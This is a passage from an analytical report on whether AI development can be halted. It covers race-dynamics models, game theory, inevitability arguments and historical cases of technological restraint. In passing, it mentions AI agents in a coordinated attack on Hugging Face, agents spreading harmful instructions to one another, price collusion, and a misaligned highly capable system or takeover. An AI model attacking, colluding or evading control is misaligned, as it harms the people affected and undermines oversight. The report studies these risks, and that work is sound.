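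Denser interaction may cause more disruptions, and closer ties between institutions may help the final failure spread. However, Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual, and she does not estimate where the critical threshold lies. People also adapt to many disruptions, and some disruptions strengthen defences, as when a cyberattack leads a company to fix its systems. The accumulative account holds only if damage outpaces this learning for a long time.

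AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes how a catastrophe could happen with no single responsible agent. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues much as before even if the people, companies or machines that carry it out are replaced. In his main story, companies adopt AI tools for management because those that do earn more. Automated companies then trade increasingly with one another, until people can no longer follow or control what they produce. Eventually this economy uses up or destroys things that people need to survive but machines do not, such as drinkable water.

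In Critch's story, no company has to want this outcome. If one slows down, others take its customers, so replacing its managers or its AI system changes little. Critics can reasonably ask why AI systems that served their owners well would not warn them and help them agree on limits. The story is most plausible if such warnings come too late, or if everyone understands the danger but no company can slow down alone without losing customers.

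This failure requires interaction, but density is probably not the main cause. Two competitors can end up in a race, and more links between them might make it easier to reach and enforce an agreement. Adding competitors is more clearly harmful, because more of them have to accept any limit.

### Which AI risks premise 3 describes

| Risk | Effect of more agents or links | Other important causes |
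|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions that spread between agents | Large, because one exposure can be enough | A weakness that many agents share |
| Group attacks like the one on Hugging Face | Large, because agents share discoveries and divide up work | A common goal, and tasks that reward cheating |
| Price collusion | Mixed, and possibly smaller with more sellers | Few competitors |
| Gradual weakening of society | Moderate, if disruptions become more frequent | Slow repair |
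| Competitive processes that nobody directs | Moderate, and larger with more competitors than with more links | No limits that bind everyone |
| One person with a dangerous tool | Small, though more users mean more risk | Access to the tool |
| One misaligned, highly capable system | Small | Its goals and capabilities |

Premise 3 therefore describes the first two risks well and the last two badly. Nobody knows how much each risk contributes to the total danger from AI, so the premise could cover most of it or only a small part. The risks can also affect one another. Repeated attacks by groups of agents might weaken the institutions that would have to contain a single powerful system, or persuade governments to prepare for one.

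Anyone who accepts premise 3 has a good reason to limit contact between agents and to avoid running too many on the same model. Both measures would allow AI development to continue, and both might have made the Hugging Face attack smaller. Neither would do much about a system that is dangerous by itself. The main options for such a system are to make it safe before anyone runs it, keep it away from anything it could use to cause serious harm, or not build it.

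## Why the trend might be impossible to halt

Whether people could decide against building a dangerous AI system depends on premise 4, that nobody can halt the growth. Those who hold it often slide between three claims:

- *Eventual arrival.* Someone will build the technology sooner or later.
- *Fixed schedule.* It will arrive at about the same date whatever anyone does.
- *Fixed form.* Nobody can affect what the technology is like or how people use it.

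The conclusion that AI can only be managed depends on more than advanced AI eventually arriving. If it is bound to come, but could come in either 2030 or 2130, no ban will last for ever, but governments could still slow development or hold it below a set level for a century. The conclusion holds only if people cannot change when advanced AI arrives but can change how it is built or used, which is what managing it means. This is a narrow position, because many safety measures take time and so can delay AI.

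Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the strongest recent statement of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely settled the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the bottom. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses now.

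That supports the claim that full automation will eventually arrive, and much of the claim that its form is fixed, but not the claim that its schedule is fixed. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay or regulation may be possible. They say the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about, which implies that its date can change. They still oppose delay, because they expect cures and material abundance to outweigh the downsides.

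The AI researcher Jan Kulveit attacked the essay on the forum LessWrong, and Barnett replied that faster AI could save billions of lives and that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent AI takeover. He may be right, but whether delay is worthwhile is a separate question from whether the outcome is inevitable. A commenter in the same discussion points out that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can stop by braking gently or by hitting a wall. Even if the car is certain to stop, how it stops matters to its passengers.

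### Inventions that several people made at once

The historical case for eventual arrival begins with inventions that different people made independently. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010) suggests that if such convergence is general, a replay of history would produce very similar inventions in a very similar order.

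The list is good evidence that inventions don't usually depend on any one inventor. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that in most of the 148 cases, the independent inventions came within the same decade. If one inventor had given up, another would typically have produced the same invention less than ten years later.

But the list does not show what would happen if nearly everyone gave up. Suppose 20 teams are working on a problem and each has a 5 per cent chance of solving it in a given year, so the average wait is about a year. If one team drops out, the wait grows by less than three weeks. If only two teams remain, it grows to about ten years. A single company leaving the AI race resembles the first case, while an agreement to stop among most of the leading developers would be closer to the second.

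The list also cannot include technologies that people could have built but never did. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, but as *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* points out, we cannot infer the rate from a large number of examples alone.

Merton's own account allows for some choice. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he describes discoveries as virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are focusing on the problem. People may have little control over the first condition, but governments and investors influence the second through what they fund.

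The same difficulty affects the essay's AI example. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This suggests that developers quickly use the compute they can get, but it doesn't show that so much compute had to exist by 2020, since that depended on how much people had invested in chips.

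In *Technocalvinism*, one of the fullest replies, Luke Drago (2025) rejects the idea that technology's course is beyond human control. Drago, whose company builds AI meant to assist individual people, argues that several choices sped up the arrival of modern AI. Google published the research behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI closer by decades. That figure is a guess. A determinist can answer that someone else would soon have done the same, and nobody can rerun history to check.

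Isolated societies offer a rough substitute for rerunning history. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago points out, however, that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves.

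Even societies that converged did so at very different times. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Existing technologies have also spread at uneven speeds. *Technological Change and the International System* summarises more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty technologies between 1820 and 2009. Adoption came in waves, even after accounting for differences between countries and technologies. This is evidence about adoption rather than invention, but it counts against the idea that technology advances at a steady pace regardless of politics or economics.

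### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states a more careful version of the claim that technologies eventually arrive, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

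His reason is that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as other knowledge advances. Funding can determine which capabilities people reach first, but better instruments and deeper understanding eventually make even a neglected project achievable with very little effort, or open another route to the same capability.

Stopping AI while the rest of science continues would be difficult because training would keep getting cheaper. Suppose that training a banned model costs $1 billion, and that better chips and methods halve the cost every two years. After 20 years, it would cost about $1 million, and many more people could afford to break the ban. A government could also restrict chips or research. If the cost then halved only every four years, it would take 40 years to reach $1 million instead of 20, though the ban would still become harder to enforce.

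The conjecture could be false. Bostrom notes that some capabilities might be too difficult to reach no matter how long people try. Others might require a particular technology that nobody ever develops, even though other research continues. A permanent ban on one kind of AI would have to be an exception of this second kind. He does not prove that such exceptions are impossible, and a conjecture about the indefinite future is hard to test with a few centuries of industrial history.

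The conjecture also doesn't specify dates, and Bostrom expressly denies that obtaining a capability means using it in a particular way, or at all. A capability's effects may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance. Someone can therefore accept the whole conjecture and still favour a thirty-year pause so that better safety methods arrive first. *Human agency at stake* similarly accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency.

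### Competition that rewards the more efficient

Competition might lead people to develop a technology that most of them would prefer to avoid. Heylighen based his claim that progress is unstoppable on competition between more and less efficient methods. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls one possible result an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

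His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that this should happen.

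Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this kind of outcome. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could agree to enforce such bans on one another. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its rivals were doing. He gives no probabilities, but he explains how to combine them. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a world government at 20 per cent, the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government at 30 per cent, and the chance of strong defence if there is neither at 20 per cent. The chance that none of them comes about, leaving an evolutionary future, is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 per cent.

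Coordination does not always need a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They monitored one another, since each fisher could see if someone else was in the wrong place. AI developers are harder to watch, and states have no court that can hold them to a promise. Assadi suggests that technology might help with both problems, for example by letting a state prove one fact about its forces without revealing others. Kulveit similarly objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating.

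Selection can also be too slow to force anyone to change course. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 2 percentage points a year faster, it takes about 35 years to become twice as large as the other. With a 10-point advantage, it takes about seven years. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though this appears to make them less competitive, and that such practices are common today. Societies are now rich enough to tolerate inefficient choices, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out many of them, but he warns that this freedom may not last.

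In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe based a limited defence of technological determinism on military and economic competition. He observed that scholars mostly use "determinism" as a criticism, and that both sides of the debate can be right at different scales. In a single laboratory or over a few years, personalities, institutions and politics can shape a technology. Across many states and long periods, states that adopt weaker weapons or less productive methods tend to lose ground, so competition leaves fewer options. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism".

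Dafoe's account is more useful than general determinism because it specifies the source of the pressure. If competition between states causes it, the pressure should weaken where states trust one another, where losing a lead does little harm or where every rival is bound by the same limit. The historian Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic, in war or elsewhere. Dafoe can accept this about individual decisions because his mechanism requires only a tendency across many of them, but premise 4 requires more than a tendency.

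Mechanize's essay relies on much the same mechanism. Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They dismiss restraint on nuclear power as a counterexample because other fuels could replace it, and restraint on human cloning because its benefits would take many decades to arrive.

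Drago complains that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since a defender can always say that a technology people did not develop must have lacked a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair if the defender judges the advantage afterwards. It would be weaker if someone had ranked technologies by expected advantage beforehand and then checked which ones people gave up. People could still dispute the ranking, though. One commenter on Kulveit's post, for example, thinks that cloning exceptional mathematicians in large numbers would be an immense advantage.

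For AI, the essay supports its claim by saying that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. That may well be true of a nation that gives up all AI. But a nation that accepted a limit on training more powerful models could still use existing ones, so it would lose only the advantage of the next generation over today's AI. That advantage could still be large, especially in war, and losing it would matter most to a state whose rivals had not accepted the same limit.

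The essay is least convincing when Barnett and colleagues argue that systems which replace workers will beat tools that assist them, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. Drago responds with the example of solar power, which was too expensive to compete until subsidies helped producers expand and learn to make it cheaply. He hopes that early investment could also make AI that assists people competitive. He admits that he cannot guarantee this, and his company would profit if he were right, as Mechanize would if full automation came. Still, even if systems that replace workers have an advantage in the long run, that does not determine what people build first or what rules they put in place before those systems arrive.

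### A race in which safety costs time

The weaker form of premise 4 rests on race dynamics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of them. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

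A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

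s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With µ = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, each chooses *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

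| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk here rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other's progress. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, but one that knows only that it is very capable itself has less reason to do so.

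Adding teams does not always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 10 and *e* = 0.5, capability matters so much more than recklessness that cutting corners rarely decides the race, and the chance of disaster is about 0.75 per cent with two teams and 0.04 per cent with five.

The model assumes that every team races, so it cannot show that a race is unstoppable. It shows how dangerous the race would be under different conditions, some of which people can change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything and that safety precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model, objects that teams may need some precautions for their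 systems to be effective at all. Where that is true, taking those precautions would help a team compete.

If safety measures do slow development, though, the model poses a problem for people who favor managing AI because they think nobody can slow it. A precaution in the model is a small slowdown. When µ is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on taking risks, and the only equilibrium has no precautions. Competition strong enough to rule out any slowdown would also rule out safety measures that slow development. Managing AI would then be limited to measures that barely slow developers, unless a rule imposed the others on every competitor.

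### When restraint depends on trust

Whether two rivals could both hold back depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose a working AI is worth 10 to the developer that builds it first, and a disaster or a rival's victory is worth 0. Each developer gets 7 if both hold back, and has an even chance of winning if both race. The table shows one developer's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

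| Choices | 20% chance that a race ends in disaster | 40% chance that a race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| This developer races alone | 8 | 6 |
| Both race | 4 | 3 |
| This developer holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

At 20 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Helbing's simulation, so both players race and get 4, although both would have preferred 7.

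At 40 per cent, a developer still does better by racing if its rival races, but not if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but each has to trust the other to stay. With these payoffs, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same.

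One game changes to the other at a 30 per cent risk of disaster. Evidence about danger can therefore alter what rational competitors do, even if nobody becomes less selfish. The evidence has to convince both sides, because a developer that believes the risk is 20 per cent will race, and its more worried rival will then race too. Penalties can have a similar effect. A fine of 2 for racing would turn the left-hand column into a stag hunt, because it would reduce the payoff from racing alone to 6.

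Developers find it harder to trust one another as their number grows. If one defector is enough to restart the race, and ten developers are each 97 per cent likely to hold back, independently of one another, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 74 per cent. This is a reason to expect restraint to become more difficult as more companies and states learn to build frontier models, and to think it might be feasible while few can.

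The example shows that "everyone is racing" is compatible with two quite different situations, and that in one of them every competitor would stop if it were confident that the others would. It does not show that AI competition is a stag hunt, because the payoffs are invented and real developers disagree about the risk and about how bad it would be to lose. Some may think that a disaster is very unlikely. Others may think that a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, a view outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues considered.

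### Whether belief in inevitability makes it true

In a stag hunt, telling people that the race is inevitable can help to start it. Suppose a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to do the same, but should race if it thinks the likelihood is only 70 per cent. If an argument for inevitability lowers its estimate from 80 to 70 per cent, it should race. The rival sees this and races too, which makes the argument look correct. *Making AI Inevitable* suggests that belief in inevitability could fulfil itself, and this is one way that could happen.

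The belief that full automation is coming anyway may also affect who works on AI. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks the company needs skilled people to hold this belief, because they are scarce and could choose to build something else. He compares its founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

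The comparison is a little unfair, because someone can believe that an event is certain and still want it to happen sooner, or want to be the one who profits from it. Hastening automation is a stated aim of the essay. But the recruiting is evidence against a fixed schedule. If hiring more engineers brings full automation closer, persuading engineers to work elsewhere should delay it, at least a little.

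The objection also has limits. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer races even if it is sure the others will hold back, so changing its beliefs about them won't stop it unless it also faces penalties or comes to see the danger differently. In the stag hunt, a developer that wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst payoff in the table, so telling everyone that restraint is possible would not be enough to make restraint safe for any one developer.

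Competitors would need some way to check what the others are doing, but in the race model the risk was lowest when teams knew least about one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. One possible answer is for inspectors to verify whether a developer is keeping to a limit without publishing how close it is to its rivals. If inspections made developers confident enough in one another to hold back, they would remove much of the reason to race. But if an agreement failed, whatever the inspections had revealed about who was ahead could make the next race more dangerous.

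## Technologies that were restrained and interactions that were cut

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people have held back many technologies that would have been profitable, which should be rare if competition left them no choice. She starts with machines that nobody builds because they would be useless to their makers, and puts an AI that would probably destroy the world in the same class. Someone might build such an AI by mistake, but there is no underlying economic incentive to do so.

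That argument works only if developers can recognise the dangerous system before they build it. A developer sees a series of small steps, most of which have made money so far, and doesn't know which step would be disastrous.

Grace's historical argument is about technologies that do have value. US drug regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though this common bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. She finds human genetic modification especially telling, because countries have barely pursued it even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

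Progress can be slow even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Penicillin did arrive, however, so the example is evidence against a fixed schedule but not against eventual arrival. Grace mainly wants to slow AI, and she complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

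### What AI Impacts found

Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that later studied a few such cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to investigate. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three investigations they completed.

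| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

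In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint in these cases to social norms, especially where regulation backed them up. An oil executive who paid for a private scheme to dim the sun, for example, would look like a villain. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something useful.

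Norms can depend on very few people, though. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the norm. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Limits on use also slowed development. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Limits on the sale of AI could similarly slow its development, because revenue from today's models pays for the next ones. But a company can improve a model on its own computers while hardly anyone outside uses it.

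Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone could have captured the value listed in the table. Society would have gained enormously if COVID-19 vaccines had arrived a month earlier, but Pfizer would have collected only a small part of that gain. He cannot tell whether the real temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could, so these cases are weaker evidence about AI than the totals suggest.

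None of the three technologies stopped everywhere. France builds nuclear plants, while Italy bans them, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. In this report's terms, the three cases are mostly slowdowns, with some national bans.

### Genes that children inherit

Countries have come closer to worldwide restraint on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids it in ratifying countries, and many other countries ban it in national law. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications since 2015. That year, the organisers of an international summit said clinical use would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and had broad public support.

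Compliance depends on ethics committees, clinic licensing and colleagues' willingness to report a breach. All three failed in China. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born the following year. His team had forged ethics documents, and the public learned of the project only after the twins' birth. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

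Grace mentions the imprisonment as a sign that the restraint is real. That seems fair, because the government might have celebrated a national first but punished it instead. The case also shows that a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment could break the rule before anyone intervened. The restraint survived partly because the breach affected three children and could not spread by itself, and partly because few parents need the technology. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. In 2025 American start-ups began to raise money for embryo-editing research, so the norm may yet weaken.

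### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, and nearly every state has since joined. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme in 1969, when its officials doubted that such weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal.

The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

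The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Korzekwa cites the programme as the best example he knows of a government doing in secret what it could not defend in public.

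For about two decades, the treaty failed to restrain one of its most powerful members. It has still helped make the weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. Such partial success might be worth less for AI. The Soviet stockpile changed little in world politics because nobody used it in war, whereas a secret AI project could give a state an advantage as soon as it worked.

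### Chemicals that anyone could detect in the air

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. States signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

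The first version of the Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998, compared with 1986. Amendments then set a deadline of 2000 for a complete phase-out, and later moved it up to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for much of their switch to alternatives. According to the United Nations, the world has eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

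States report how much they produce and trade, and the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air, without a defector or permission to enter a factory, although the cheating can go on for years. In 2018 they announced that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, even though reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there took action, and emissions soon fell again.

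The Montreal Protocol has lasted for almost forty years and shows that states can remove a technology that large industries depend on. People did not have to give up refrigeration, though, because chemical companies developed other gases, and the leading producer, DuPont, could sell those instead. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so states agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

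### Restraint before the invention

By contrast, nobody has made mirror life yet. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. It might also be unaffected by viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The group asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought nobody would be able to create mirror bacteria for at least a decade. They did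 not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

In 2026 the restraint is still largely voluntary. No laboratory is known to have made a mirror organism, and no treaty deals specifically with making one. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents of any origin, so it would forbid a mirror weapon. It would not forbid a well-meant experiment, and no inspectors look for such experiments.

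It is too early to call this a success, since nobody could have broken the rule yet. The case does show that researchers will sometimes abandon a goal because of an argument alone, before there are victims or large profits. That was probably easier for a small field than it would be for the AI industry, where many thousands of people have already invested money or careers.

### Britain cuts its contacts by three-quarters

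Unlike these four cases, which concern particular technologies, the COVID-19 lockdowns restrained interaction itself, so they come closest to what premise 4 says nobody can do. On 23 March 2020 the British government told people to stay at home except for essential purposes. From the next day, Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, asked 1,356 adults whom they had met in person the day before. The average was 2.8 people, 74 per cent fewer than the 10.8 in a survey from 2005–06.

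Jarvis and colleagues used this to estimate the change in the virus's reproduction number. They assumed that the chance of infection per contact and the length of the infectious period had stayed the same, so that the number would fall in line with contacts. After allowing for how much different age groups mix, they found the number would be 0.24 times its earlier value. An initial value of 2.6 would therefore fall to about 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.89, which is entirely below the threshold of 1.

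The researchers projected the figure of 0.62 from people's behaviour and did not measure infections. People who obeyed the rules may also have been more willing to answer the survey, and the researchers had to take contacts between children from an older survey. When they assumed that children aged 5 to 17 had mixed half as much before the pandemic as the older survey suggested, the estimate rose to 0.69. The researchers also could not use the survey to separate the effect of the order from that of fear, because people had started to keep apart several days before the order.

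*Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that 13.7 per cent of people in Britain had more than 20 contacts a day before the pandemic, but only 0.4 per cent did in the first lockdown. This drop matters because a few well-connected people can carry a cascade a long way, as in Watts's networks. *CoMix* reports that average contacts also fell in Belgium, by as much as 80 per cent.

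Adults' social contacts in England stayed low for a year, although they rose and fell with the rules. *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gimma, Munday and colleagues, 2022) found that adults under 60 averaged between 2.4 and 4.9 contacts a day from March 2020 to March 2021. Even the highest figure was less than half of the 11.4 that the same age group reported in 2005–06. Adults' contacts remained low until August after the first lockdown but rebounded much faster after the second. Schoolchildren's contacts returned almost to normal as soon as schools fully reopened, averaging 15.1 a day in September 2020 compared with 15.4 in 2005–06.

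Over the longer term, social contact in the UK has only partly rebounded. Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026) found in *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic* that people averaged 9.1 contacts a day across all ages in the winter of 2024–25, up from 6.5 in late 2022, when no formal restrictions remained, but below the 11.7 recorded in 2005–06. The surveys used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between weekdays and weekends has shrunk, which suggests that people now meet less at work and school.

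The economic loss was very large. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that the British economy shrank by 20 per cent in April 2020 alone, and that in June it was still 17.2 per cent smaller than in February. ONS put the fall between April and June at 19.8 per cent, the largest in any quarter since records began in 1955. Its early estimate for the whole of 2020 was a fall of 9.8 per cent, the worst since 1709, and its *Updating our estimates of the pandemic’s effects on the UK’s economy* (2022) warned that ONS would revise the level of output in 2020 downwards. The lockdown did not cause all of this, since many people would have avoided shops and restaurants during a pandemic anyway. But these figures leave out much of the harm from loneliness and lost schooling.

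Earlier action might have reduced the harm. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid Inquiry, 2025) reports the official inquiry's conclusion that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. The inquiry estimated that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the lockdown had begun a week sooner, according to *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025). Reported cases were growing by about 20 per cent a day just before the lockdown. At that rate they multiply by 3.6 in a week, so even a short delay means starting from a much larger outbreak.

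The British experience refutes the claim that nobody can reduce interaction density. A government and a frightened public cut it by about three-quarters within weeks. They cut only in-person contact, though, and demand for internet bandwidth jumped in the same year as people moved meetings, lessons and shopping online, where the virus could not spread. The example therefore supports a narrower form of restraint, which blocks the links that carry a danger and lets others grow. People could also resume contact once vaccines reduced the need for distance. A pause in AI development would need a comparable advance in the meantime, such as better methods of control.

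### How AI compares

The cases differ in how visible the harm was, how many producers there were, whether substitutes existed, how easy it was to check compliance, and how much armed forces wanted the technology. In the table, "helps" means a feature made restraint easier. The ratings are judgements.

| Case | Visible harm | Number of producers | Substitutes | Verification | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
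| Heritable genome editing | Mixed | Hinders | Helps | Mixed | Helps |
| Biological weapons | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Hinders | Mixed |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Mirror life | Hinders | Helps | Mixed | Hinders | Helps |
| Contacts in Britain, 2020 | Helps | Hinders | Mixed | Mixed | Helps |
| Frontier AI | Mixed | Helps, for now | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders |

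AI has caused visible harm, including the attack on Hugging Face, but the catastrophe that would justify stopping it is still a prediction. Past accidents suggest that a worse incident could change opinion quickly. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite old disasters, though he can't say whether the disasters caused the opposition or only gave it better arguments. Public reactions are also hard to steer. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, though it could equally have been a reason to build safer reactors.

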